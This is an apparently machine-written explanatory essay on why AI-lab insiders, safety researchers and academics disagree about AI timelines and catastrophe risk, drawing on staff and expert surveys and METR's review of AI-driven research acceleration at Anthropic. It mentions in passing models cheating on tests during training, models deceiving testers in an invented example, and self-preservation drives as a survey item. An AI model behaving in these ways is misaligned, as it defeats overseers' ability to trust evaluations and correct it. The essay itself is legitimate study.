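# Why groups of machine learning researchers disagree about AI risk: exposure, selection and incentives

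## The groups, the disagreement and the three explanations

Machine learning researchers disagree about how soon AI will match human abilities and how dangerous it will be when it does. The disagreement partly follows occupation. People who build or study the most advanced systems at leading companies tend to expect such AI sooner than academics do, and many of them, especially those who work on safety, think a catastrophe is more likely. The work may change their minds (exposure), people who already hold these views may take the jobs (selection), or holding these views may bring money, funding and status (incentives). Academics have their own careers and rewards, so any explanation must account for their views too.

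A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An insider is anyone who works for one. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as human-level performance at most tasks, which researchers often call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A person's risk estimate is the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

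### Who the groups are

Inside the labs, capabilities staff make models more capable or more useful, and safety staff find, measure or reduce the dangers. Anthropic's *Research* page lists several teams that do safety work, including an alignment team that studies the risks of models, an interpretability team that studies how models work internally, and a Frontier Red Team that stress-tests models.

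Safety work and capabilities work overlap. A red team tries to find the full extent of what a model can do, and the people improving the model want to know that too. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Safety staff need access to much the same models as the people who build them. Anthropic (2026), in the agenda for its in-house institute, repeated its older argument that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. So if safety and capabilities staff at one company disagree, a difference in access alone probably does not explain it.

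Outside the labs, some researchers at universities, non-profits and government institutes work on scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computation and data. They are a useful comparison group because they know the technical subject behind many short timelines but usually lack the insiders' pay and access to unreleased models. The other academics are the large remainder of the field. They work in computer vision, robotics, statistics or learning theory, and may use large models without studying how they improve.

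People often move between these groups or belong to more than one. Doctoral students take internships at labs, professors hold part-time posts there, and a good deal of safety research happens in universities and non-profits. Surveys make the groups harder to separate, because their "industry" category usually covers any company that employs machine learning engineers, and many of those companies train no frontier models.

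### Two gaps

"Insiders are more worried about AI" can mean that they expect it sooner or that they expect it to go worse. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalled that his research team at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." These are claims about when powerful AI arrives, how quickly it then improves, how much it transforms the economy, and whether it brings catastrophe. A person can believe that powerful AI will arrive soon without believing that it will bring catastrophe.

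An engineer can expect AI to do most jobs as well as people by 2030 and, without contradicting herself, put the chance of a catastrophe at half a percent. She may think that models will remain tools without goals of their own, that operators can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that serious faults will first appear as small ones. A philosopher might not expect such AI until 2080 and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%.

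The relation between the two views is roughly a product:

P(catastrophe by 2100) ≈ P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Two people can agree on either factor and disagree widely on the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a case. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people with high risk estimates and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet at the end of the project their medians for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. Almost all of the disagreement was therefore about the chance of catastrophe given powerful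 AI, which a crude division of the medians puts at about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned.

The two groups could agree about 2100 and still disagree about 2030, and they did differ about how fast change would follow the arrival of advanced AI. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some of their apparent disagreement about danger is therefore about the timing of this later stage, which most timelines don't measure.

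A small survey hints that the two gaps can even point in opposite directions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Industry respondents agreed slightly less than academics that AGI is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18), but agreed more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). Safety researchers, on average, disagreed with both statements (1.86 and 1.57). Fewer than twenty respondents came from industry, so the differences between industry and academia could easily be chance, and few or none of the industry respondents may have worked at a frontier lab.

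Evidence about one gap therefore cannot replace evidence about the other. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This is a gap in timelines, and it is with the public rather than with academics. The two gaps may also have different causes. Watching a model improve from month to month is much more direct evidence of how soon AI will reach some level than of whether people could control it once it did. A shareholder in a lab gains if powerful AI arrives soon, but has little to gain from believing that it will be lethal.

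### Three explanations

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published an early list of possible explanations. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) used a collection of public predictions to compare AGI researchers with other AI researchers. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for human-level AI of 2033 among the AGI researchers and 2051 among the others. About 85% of the AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The data were rough because the predictions spanned at least 12 years and people who volunteer predictions tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys.

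Grace offered three possible reasons for the 18-year difference. AGI researchers might be close enough to the work to see something that others had not yet heard about. People who are optimistic about AGI might be more likely to enter the subfield, and Grace found it hard to imagine that this played no part. The researchers might also be underestimating how long their own projects will take, a common error called the planning fallacy. Grace did not list money or status, but both are now a regular part of the argument, and the three explanations below include them.

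The exposure explanation is that what people see and do in the job changes their beliefs. It applies to a researcher if she would now think differently had she started with the same views and received the same pay, but without the information that came with the job. Exposure doesn't necessarily make beliefs more accurate. For example, doing the work can lead to the planning fallacy, and seeing a good demonstration can leave a researcher too impressed.

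The selection explanation is that earlier beliefs decide who seeks, gets and keeps the job. Selection explains little about a researcher who would have come to her present views after a few years at the lab even if she had arrived with those of an average academic. It explains a lot if, with those views, she would have remained a sceptic or never applied. Carlsmith is a fairly clear case. Before joining Anthropic in November 2025 he had published long reports on power-seeking and scheming AI, and *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He cannot have got that estimate from working there. But he had spent nearly seven years at an organisation that paid him to think about these questions, so exposure, selection and incentives may all have shaped the belief he arrived with.

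Employers select as well. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. The question screens for motives rather than beliefs, though the two are probably related.

The incentive explanation is that pay, funding or status rewards people for holding certain beliefs or for stating them. The test is to hold fixed a researcher's information and her views at entry, but make her income and standing independent of what she thinks. People use this explanation against both sides. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, argues that people who know the field well have incentives for doomsaying. Critics of the labs point to employees' shares, which lose value if a safety worry halts a product. In the comments under *Leaving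 Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one Anthropic employee thought the shares had only a tiny effect on their judgement, and named their social environment, a stable high-status job and the pull of being in the know as other pressures. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, which is a fair objection to any such self-report.

Colleagues' opinions are hard to classify as either exposure or incentive, since a researcher may move towards her colleagues' view because they seem well informed or because dissent is lonely. The distinction matters because peers seem to have a lot of influence. In the Forecasting Research Institute project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk.

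The three explanations can all be partly true, even of one person. A researcher may already be worried about AI risk when she joins a team, then see evidence there that would have worried her anyway, and work with colleagues who respect that worry. Removing any one of these causes would not change her view.

The three explanations also have to account for academics' views. On the exposure explanation, academics have longer timelines because they have not seen the labs' unreleased models, or because they see failures that insiders overlook. On the selection explanation, researchers who come to expect short timelines leave for the labs, so the average view in universities shifts towards longer timelines even if nobody who stays changes their mind. On the incentive explanation, grant panels and reviewers may treat talk of extinction as unserious, and professors have a reason to doubt scaling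 if it threatens their specialism. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Reading the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. About 70% of the academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation.

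### An accounting identity

For average views, the possible causes add up as follows:

**observed gap = difference at entry + change from information + change from rewards + effect of attrition + difference between what people say and what they believe**

Each term compares the two groups. News that moves insiders and academics equally, such as the release of a famous product, cancels out.

Suppose that Ruth joins a frontier lab's safety team straight after her doctorate and is typical of those who join with her. The difference at entry is that she arrives with a higher risk estimate than the people who stay in academia. The change from information comes when she watches unreleased models deceive their testers at work and raises her estimate, while academics later read some of the same results and change theirs less. The change from rewards comes because her standing in the team improves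 a little when she takes dangers seriously, while academics lose some standing if they do the same, and both adjust their beliefs.

Then some of Ruth's most alarmed colleagues resign. Her own estimate stays put, but the average among those who remain falls. This is attrition, and it does happen: Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns. Finally a survey arrives, and Ruth, wary of a headline about her employer, writes down a lower number than she believes. With invented figures, in percentage points, the sum might look like this:

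| Term | Ruth's group | Academics | Contribution to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief at entry | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Change from information | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Change from rewards | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Effect of attrition | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stated minus believed | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Survey result | 10 | 5 | +5 |

The survey shows a gap of 5 points, although the people still in the two groups actually differ by 7. The gap would also be 5 points if Ruth's group had started at 10% and nothing had happened since. Exposure corresponds to the information term, selection to entry and attrition, and incentives to rewards and most of the difference between what people say and what they believe.

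The sum is true by definition only if every change of mind is assigned to either information or rewards, but some changes belong to both. For example, Ruth may take the deception results more seriously because her team admires people who do. The terms in the sum also change over time. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 staff. The average belief at entry in 2021 is therefore a poor guide to what a recent recruit believed on joining.

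Grace tried to work backwards from the researchers' views to their causes. The planning fallacy should make AGI researchers' predictions look like everyone else's, with all the waiting times shortened in proportion. Selection should make them look like the optimistic end of the wider field. Expertise might narrow the range of predicted dates, or leave some dates that no well-informed researcher predicts. Grace concluded that all three would produce similar graphs and that all three roughly fitted the data.

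## What surveys show about the size of the disagreement

The surveys leave the size of the disagreement uncertain. They have compared lab staff with the general public, company employees with university employees, and safety researchers with other AI experts, but none of the main ones compares frontier-lab staff with academics on both timelines and catastrophe.

The survey results only partly support the usual account of the disagreement. At least one lab's staff expect very rapid progress, and safety researchers worry about catastrophe more than most academics do. But people in the AI industry as a whole don't seem more worried than academics, and on some questions they are less so.

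### What lab staff expect

The best figures on insiders come from Anthropic, which polled its own employees from 9 to 12 August 2026 and received 1,334 answers, from every department. From 11 to 23 August, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. Sacher and colleagues published the comparison in October. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park Jeong-hwan, 2026), a summary for Korean programmers, describes how the two polls differed.

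Making a Nobel-level discovery was one of eight tasks on a list that began with writing an everyday email. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it to do so. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, and the gap of 91% to 39% appeared only in their answers about 2030.

On average, staff also thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do 75% of their own work, measured in hours, while US adults with jobs said 28%. Over half of the staff put the figure at 80% or more, compared with 5% of US workers.

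Agreement is limited even about the present. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task suited to AI takes them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Both groups may be right, since AI saves a programmer much more time than it saves a nurse. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of the labour market. This is an exposure explanation, but it can't be tested against selection with this poll, because nobody asked the staff what they had expected before they joined.

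Sacher and colleagues used Anthropic's own economic model to calculate the economic growth in 2030 implied by each person's survey answers. They included the 3,259 US adults and 1,093 employees who had answered all the necessary questions. The median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4%, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

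The two polls used different methods. Morning Consult drew on an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers. Members of the public could also say that they didn't know, and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did, depending on the question. Counting them as people who do not expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, so leaving them out does not exaggerate the gap. A repeat poll of 7,613 adults in September put the public's figure at 44%, the largest change on any question.

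A more serious worry is that most employees may not have answered. If Anthropic had about 5,000 staff in August, roughly 27% of them took part. Employees who doubt the company's view of the future may have been less keen to answer their employer's survey. But even if everyone who didn't answer thought as the public does, the figure for the whole company would be 53%, well above the public's 39%. The gap between Anthropic and the public is therefore real, though the 91% figure could overstate it.

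But the public is a poor substitute for academics. A professor of machine learning reads the technical papers and may use the same models every day, and her answers could be close to either group's. The poll also does not cover catastrophe. Park lists its subjects as capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and re-employment. The closest subject to danger was unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

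### Timelines in the wider field

The best-known figures for the rest of the field are from October 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A survey of 738 authors the year before had put the 50% date at 2060. These results combine answers from researchers at universities and companies, so they describe the field as a whole rather than academia.

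AI Impacts also asked about timelines in terms of occupations instead of tasks. The 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two milestones are not quite the same, but a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. In AI Impacts' older collection of public predictions, the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was 18 years. The wording of a question can therefore matter nearly four times as much as a researcher's field appeared to, so comparing groups is of little use unless they answered the same question.

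The 91% of Anthropic staff can't be compared directly with the authors' date of 2047. A Nobel-level discovery is one achievement, while outperforming people at every task requires thousands of abilities, including dull physical ones. AI also progressed for almost three years between the two surveys. A researcher who answered 2047 in 2023 could agree with Anthropic's staff in 2026 without having changed her mind.

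The Forecasting Research Institute avoids these problems in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose first results came out in late 2025. The institute asks the same questions of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, and it found no systematic differences between their forecasts. This is evidence against a large general gap between industry and academia, but it is weaker evidence about insiders, because the industry group includes many people from outside the frontier labs.

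Some of the panel's questions are also hard to interpret. For one of them, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which is not necessarily the probability that panellists assign to it. Two panellists could both answer 23% while expecting quite different futures. One might be certain that progress will fall just short of the "rapid" description, but expect 23% of her colleagues to choose it anyway. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose it.

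The claim that insiders have shorter timelines than academics rests mostly on separate surveys, old predictions and insiders' public statements. It is probably true of Anthropic, since it would be surprising if academics came close to its staff's 91% on the same question. But the size of the gap is unknown and could be ten points or fifty.

### Risk by occupation

Field did put the same statements about risk to people in different occupations. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. The published percentages fit a breakdown of just 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Each group's average agreement with five of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), was as follows:

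| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

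Respondents in industry and academia seem to have similar views. The two groups differ by no more than about 1.3 standard errors on any of the nine statements in the survey, and researchers usually want at least two before they take a difference seriously.

Although the sample included few safety researchers, they rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated much more firmly than academics did, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. The two groups differed almost as much on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, but safety researchers were only slightly more likely to think that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. If that result holds in a larger sample, the disagreement is less about whether such drives will appear than about whether people could cope with them.

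Most of these safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a programme for people who want to work on AI safety. The fellowship also funded the survey. Because these researchers were not typical lab employees, the gap between them and the academics may or may not resemble the gap between academics and safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Field's statements also measure timelines and risk estimates only loosely. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a timeline with a judgment about whether to worry, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks it will be harmless has no good way to answer. Whether risks are "overstated" depends on whose statements the respondent has in mind, and someone with a 5% risk estimate might well agree after hearing a colleague say 50%. Field also reports "AGI timelines" by occupation, but he had asked when people thought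 AGI *should* be built. About 36% of the industry respondents, which would be five people, preferred rapid development.

The survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not discuss AGI or extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. With about 22 readers per text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading is a weak test of how years in a job might change someone's opinions.

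Academic AI experts trust companies less than experts in industry do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,013 US-based experts conducted from August to October 2024. Pew found them through lists of authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so academics' greater distrust did not extend to every institution.

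The 21-point gap between sectors on trust has several possible explanations. Company employees were judging their own employers or similar firms, and may have been generous or may have known more about what those firms do. The groups may also have differed in their make-up. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, a wider gap than the one between sectors on trust. If the university group included more women, that could explain some of the difference between the sectors.

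The distrust of companies that Pew found counts against the idea that people outside them are generally more relaxed about AI. But distrust isn't necessarily fear of extinction, since a professor may distrust the companies because of biased hiring software or careless use of personal data.

No comparable survey of risk estimates exists for frontier-lab staff, and the nearest substitute is journalism. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful models can be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These accounts show that serious worry exists inside both companies, but they can't show how common it is, since people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter.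 The same limitation applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about slowing automated AI research. It has 1,171 signatures from lab employees, but nobody knows how many others read it and declined to sign.

### Calm and alarmed answers from the same field

Broad surveys of AI researchers have produced headlines that seem to contradict each other. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, thought it at least 10% likely that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. A team at University College London (UCL) later surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that existential threats were not what worried most of them.

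According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team instead asked people in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" It then sorted thousands of written answers by hand. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still write "misinformation", because she can see it happening now. The answers show which worry comes to mind first, but not how likely respondents think other risks are.

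Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts' survey asked people to estimate the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Asking for a number makes the possibility seem worth quantifying. Someone who has never thought about the matter also has to answer on the spot, and 1% or 5% comes to mind more readily than 0.03%. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, who spent weeks on the same subject, ended with a median of 0.12%.

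If this is what happened, a survey of this kind would raise the overall estimate and also make academics and safety researchers look more alike than they are. Academics who had given the question little thought would have written down round numbers higher than their considered view, while safety researchers, who think about it at work, would have given answers closer to their real estimates.

Most respondents in both surveys were optimistic on balance. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw roughly equal amounts and 9% saw more risks. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A poll that asks only about the balance of benefits and risks would miss their concern.

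These results are also getting old, since the UCL team collected its responses in summer 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A more recent poll suggests that researchers have become more worried. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But this figure concerns policy, and a person can want a slowdown because she expects a catastrophe, because she fears for people's jobs, or because she thinks regulators need time. The figure also combines people who would slow development a little with people who would end it, and it does not separate insiders from academics.

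### Who answers, and who asks

Most people who receive these surveys don't reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose a fifth of all researchers are very worried about AI, and 20% of them reply to a survey about AI risk, compared with 7.5% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be 10%, about the same as in Field's survey, but the very worried would make up 40% of respondents, twice their true share. Surveys could also understate worry if sceptical researchers are more likely to reply because they want to say the fears are unfounded.

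A bias of this sort is probably stronger in some groups than in others, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. A lab employee may worry that her answers will leak or embarrass her employer, while a professor has no such concern. Safety researchers have a professional interest in surveys about safety, so even the less worried among them may reply. An academic in computer vision might reply only if she has strong feelings about the subject, in which case the academics who answer would hold more extreme views than their colleagues, in one direction or the other.

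The people who write the questions also have views. Anthropic sells the technology whose progress it asked about. A safety fellowship paid for Field's survey. In the UCL team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) set out to learn whether a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" represented researchers' opinions. This background helps explain why an organisation concerned with extinction asked for its probability, while a centre for responsible innovation asked an open question. It does not mean that anyone distorted the results.

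### What the surveys leave out

The table separates what respondents were actually asked from the conclusions that people often draw.

| Comparison | Measured | Inferred | Not measured by these surveys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab staff and the public: timelines | 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher and colleagues) | Staff at other labs have similar expectations | Answers to the same questions at other labs |
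| Lab staff and academics: timelines | No systematic difference between industry in general and other experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Frontier-lab staff have shorter timelines than academics | Both groups' answers to one question at one time |
| Lab staff and academics: risk | No clear difference between industry in general and academia (Field) | Worry is common inside the labs, judging by press reports and an open letter | Risk estimates from a representative sample of lab staff |
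| Safety researchers and others: risk | Safety researchers reject the view that risks are overstated much more firmly than academics do (Field) | Safety staff at the labs resemble the fellows in Field's sample | Risk estimates of safety and capabilities staff at the same lab |
| Universities and companies: trust | 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts have little or no confidence in firms to act responsibly (Pew) | Academics' distrust extends to catastrophic risks | How far fear of catastrophe explains the distrust |
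| Change over time | AI authors gave earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022 (AI Impacts) | Individual researchers changed their minds | The same people's views before and after they joined a lab |

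## Exposure: the case that building large models changes minds

Without surveys of recruits' views before and after they join a lab, the evidence for the exposure explanation comes from comparing what insiders and outsiders can see, and from individuals who changed their minds.

People who hold this view tell roughly this story. A new employee arrives at an AI lab with the usual academic doubts. Her team forecasts how well a large model will perform, and both this forecast and the next prove correct. She uses a model months before the public does and finds that it can do part of her job. During training, she also catches it cheating on its tests. After two years she expects powerful AI soon, worries about it, and believes most professors would feel the same if they had spent those years at the lab. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards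 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people with inside information were "already shouting from the rooftops" that it had shortened their timelines. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

### What people see on the job

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how well a larger run will do. It usually predicts the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next word in a text. In its simplest form:

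loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and researchers estimate a and b from the small runs. With b = 0.05, roughly the value OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 11%, and 10,000 times as much lowers it by 37%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the loss of its model GPT-4 from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

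Anyone can read about scaling laws, but readers mostly hear of the predictions that worked. An engineer who has used a scaling law had to predict a model's loss before an expensive training run and then compare the prediction with the result. She also knows how many of her team's other predictions failed. If most of them succeeded, she has better grounds than the reader for trusting the next one. But nobody knows which loss corresponds to human-level ability at most jobs. Her good record of predicting loss may make her too confident about predicting ability, where she has no record.

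Labs have sometimes known important scaling results before they were published. In 2022 DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computation between model size and training data. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research in May 2026, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew these laws.

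Insiders also use models before anyone else. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. An employee who shortened her timeline during those months had a good reason that she couldn't share, and she would have looked like an enthusiast to an outsider. Early access can also alarm people. Many of the employees Mills described were afraid of models that the public had never used.

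Insiders can also sometimes retrain a model with one thing changed to see whether a behaviour goes away, while outside researchers can usually test only the finished model. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a careers guide, suggests that staff might have stronger models, more computation and better experimental infrastructure than they would elsewhere. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about how training works by running similar experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

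Training failures bear more directly on risk. Staff see which faults recur, what the company does about them, and whether the fix works or only hides the problem. They also see how managers react to bad news. Some employees Buck knows learned things about training that moderately changed their views on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Others told him that the private information made little difference. The essay does not specify whether those who changed their views became more or less worried, and either is possible. For example, an engineer who sees her team fix a deceptive model in an afternoon may well become less worried.

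The newest evidence is the lab's own pace of work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cited informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models had made their work about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains. In a trial in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic issued in February, concluded that the company's internal staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its framing and small sample. AI tools have improved greatly since the 2025 trial, so today's staff could be right that AI speeds them up and still be far off about how much.

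### How far ahead insiders are

Buck and Anders tried to quantify the insiders' advantage. Buck guessed that, for learning more about making AI go well, joining a frontier lab would be as useful to him as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer, though he had not run a proper survey.

He thought the most valuable private information concerned safety work. Employees know far more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well, which problems come up, and how safety training interacts with capability training. For example, very little is public about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values.

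Knowledge of what new models can do came next, and he thought insiders' lead there had shrunk because competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish testing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after staff began using it. Insiders can be surprised too, as the people who built ChatGPT seem to have been by its success.

Buck gave the least weight to secret algorithms. Open-weight models are not far behind closed models, which suggests the secrets don't matter very much, although the open-weight models' developers have probably trained them partly on the closed models' output. He also thought most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on the details of training. Exceptions included the Chinchilla laws and the early work on reasoning models.

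Employees don't see everything, either. They learn about their own company, though its teams keep some secrets from one another, and they hear about competitors through rumour. Buck guessed that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and people like Buck don't.

The estimate of 2.5 months is for "someone like him", and Buck talks to lab researchers all the time and hears the news that circulates among them. A professor of computer vision who last looked closely at language models a year ago is much further behind, mostly on information that is already public. The estimate is therefore probably far too low for the gap between insiders and typical academics.

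The essay also warned that the lead could grow if AI began to speed up one company's research. A company well ahead of its rivals would have less reason to release its best models. By the autumn of 2026 there were signs of this. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quoted, noted that AI companies had unreleased models more powerful than any the public could use.

The best evidence on the size of the private gap comes from METR. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on models, computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were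 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the estimate, which is based on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores on a single scale. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

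Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR, which saw the material, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain.

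The headline figure was already mostly public. According to Mowshowitz, six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, and later one of about 1.7. The newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Outsiders mainly lacked the grounds for thinking that AI had caused the acceleration, and they still lack them because Anthropic redacted those too.

Anthropic's August risk report gives another measure of the gap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that models from mid-July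 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this in November, nearly four months later. This delay is a little longer than Buck's 2.5 months but of the same order of magnitude, at least for the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, argued that even the public figure implies something striking about life inside the lab. Her reasoning runs as follows. Progress depends on both computation and algorithms, so if it has doubled without faster growth in computation, algorithms must be improving at perhaps two to three times the old rate. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour times computation:

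research output ∝ √(labour × computation)

If computation stays fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so she raised her guess to about ten times the labour. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, though both numbers are uncertain. If either is roughly right, Anthropic researchers have seen their own jobs change in a way that few professors have.

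### People who changed their minds

The case of METR's evaluators is the closest thing to an experiment on exposure. Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work but did not pay them, and their jobs did not depend on the company. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected to find substantial acceleration. After seeing the private data, they concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The exposure explanation predicts this change of mind, and neither selection into a lab nor a lab's pay can easily account for it.

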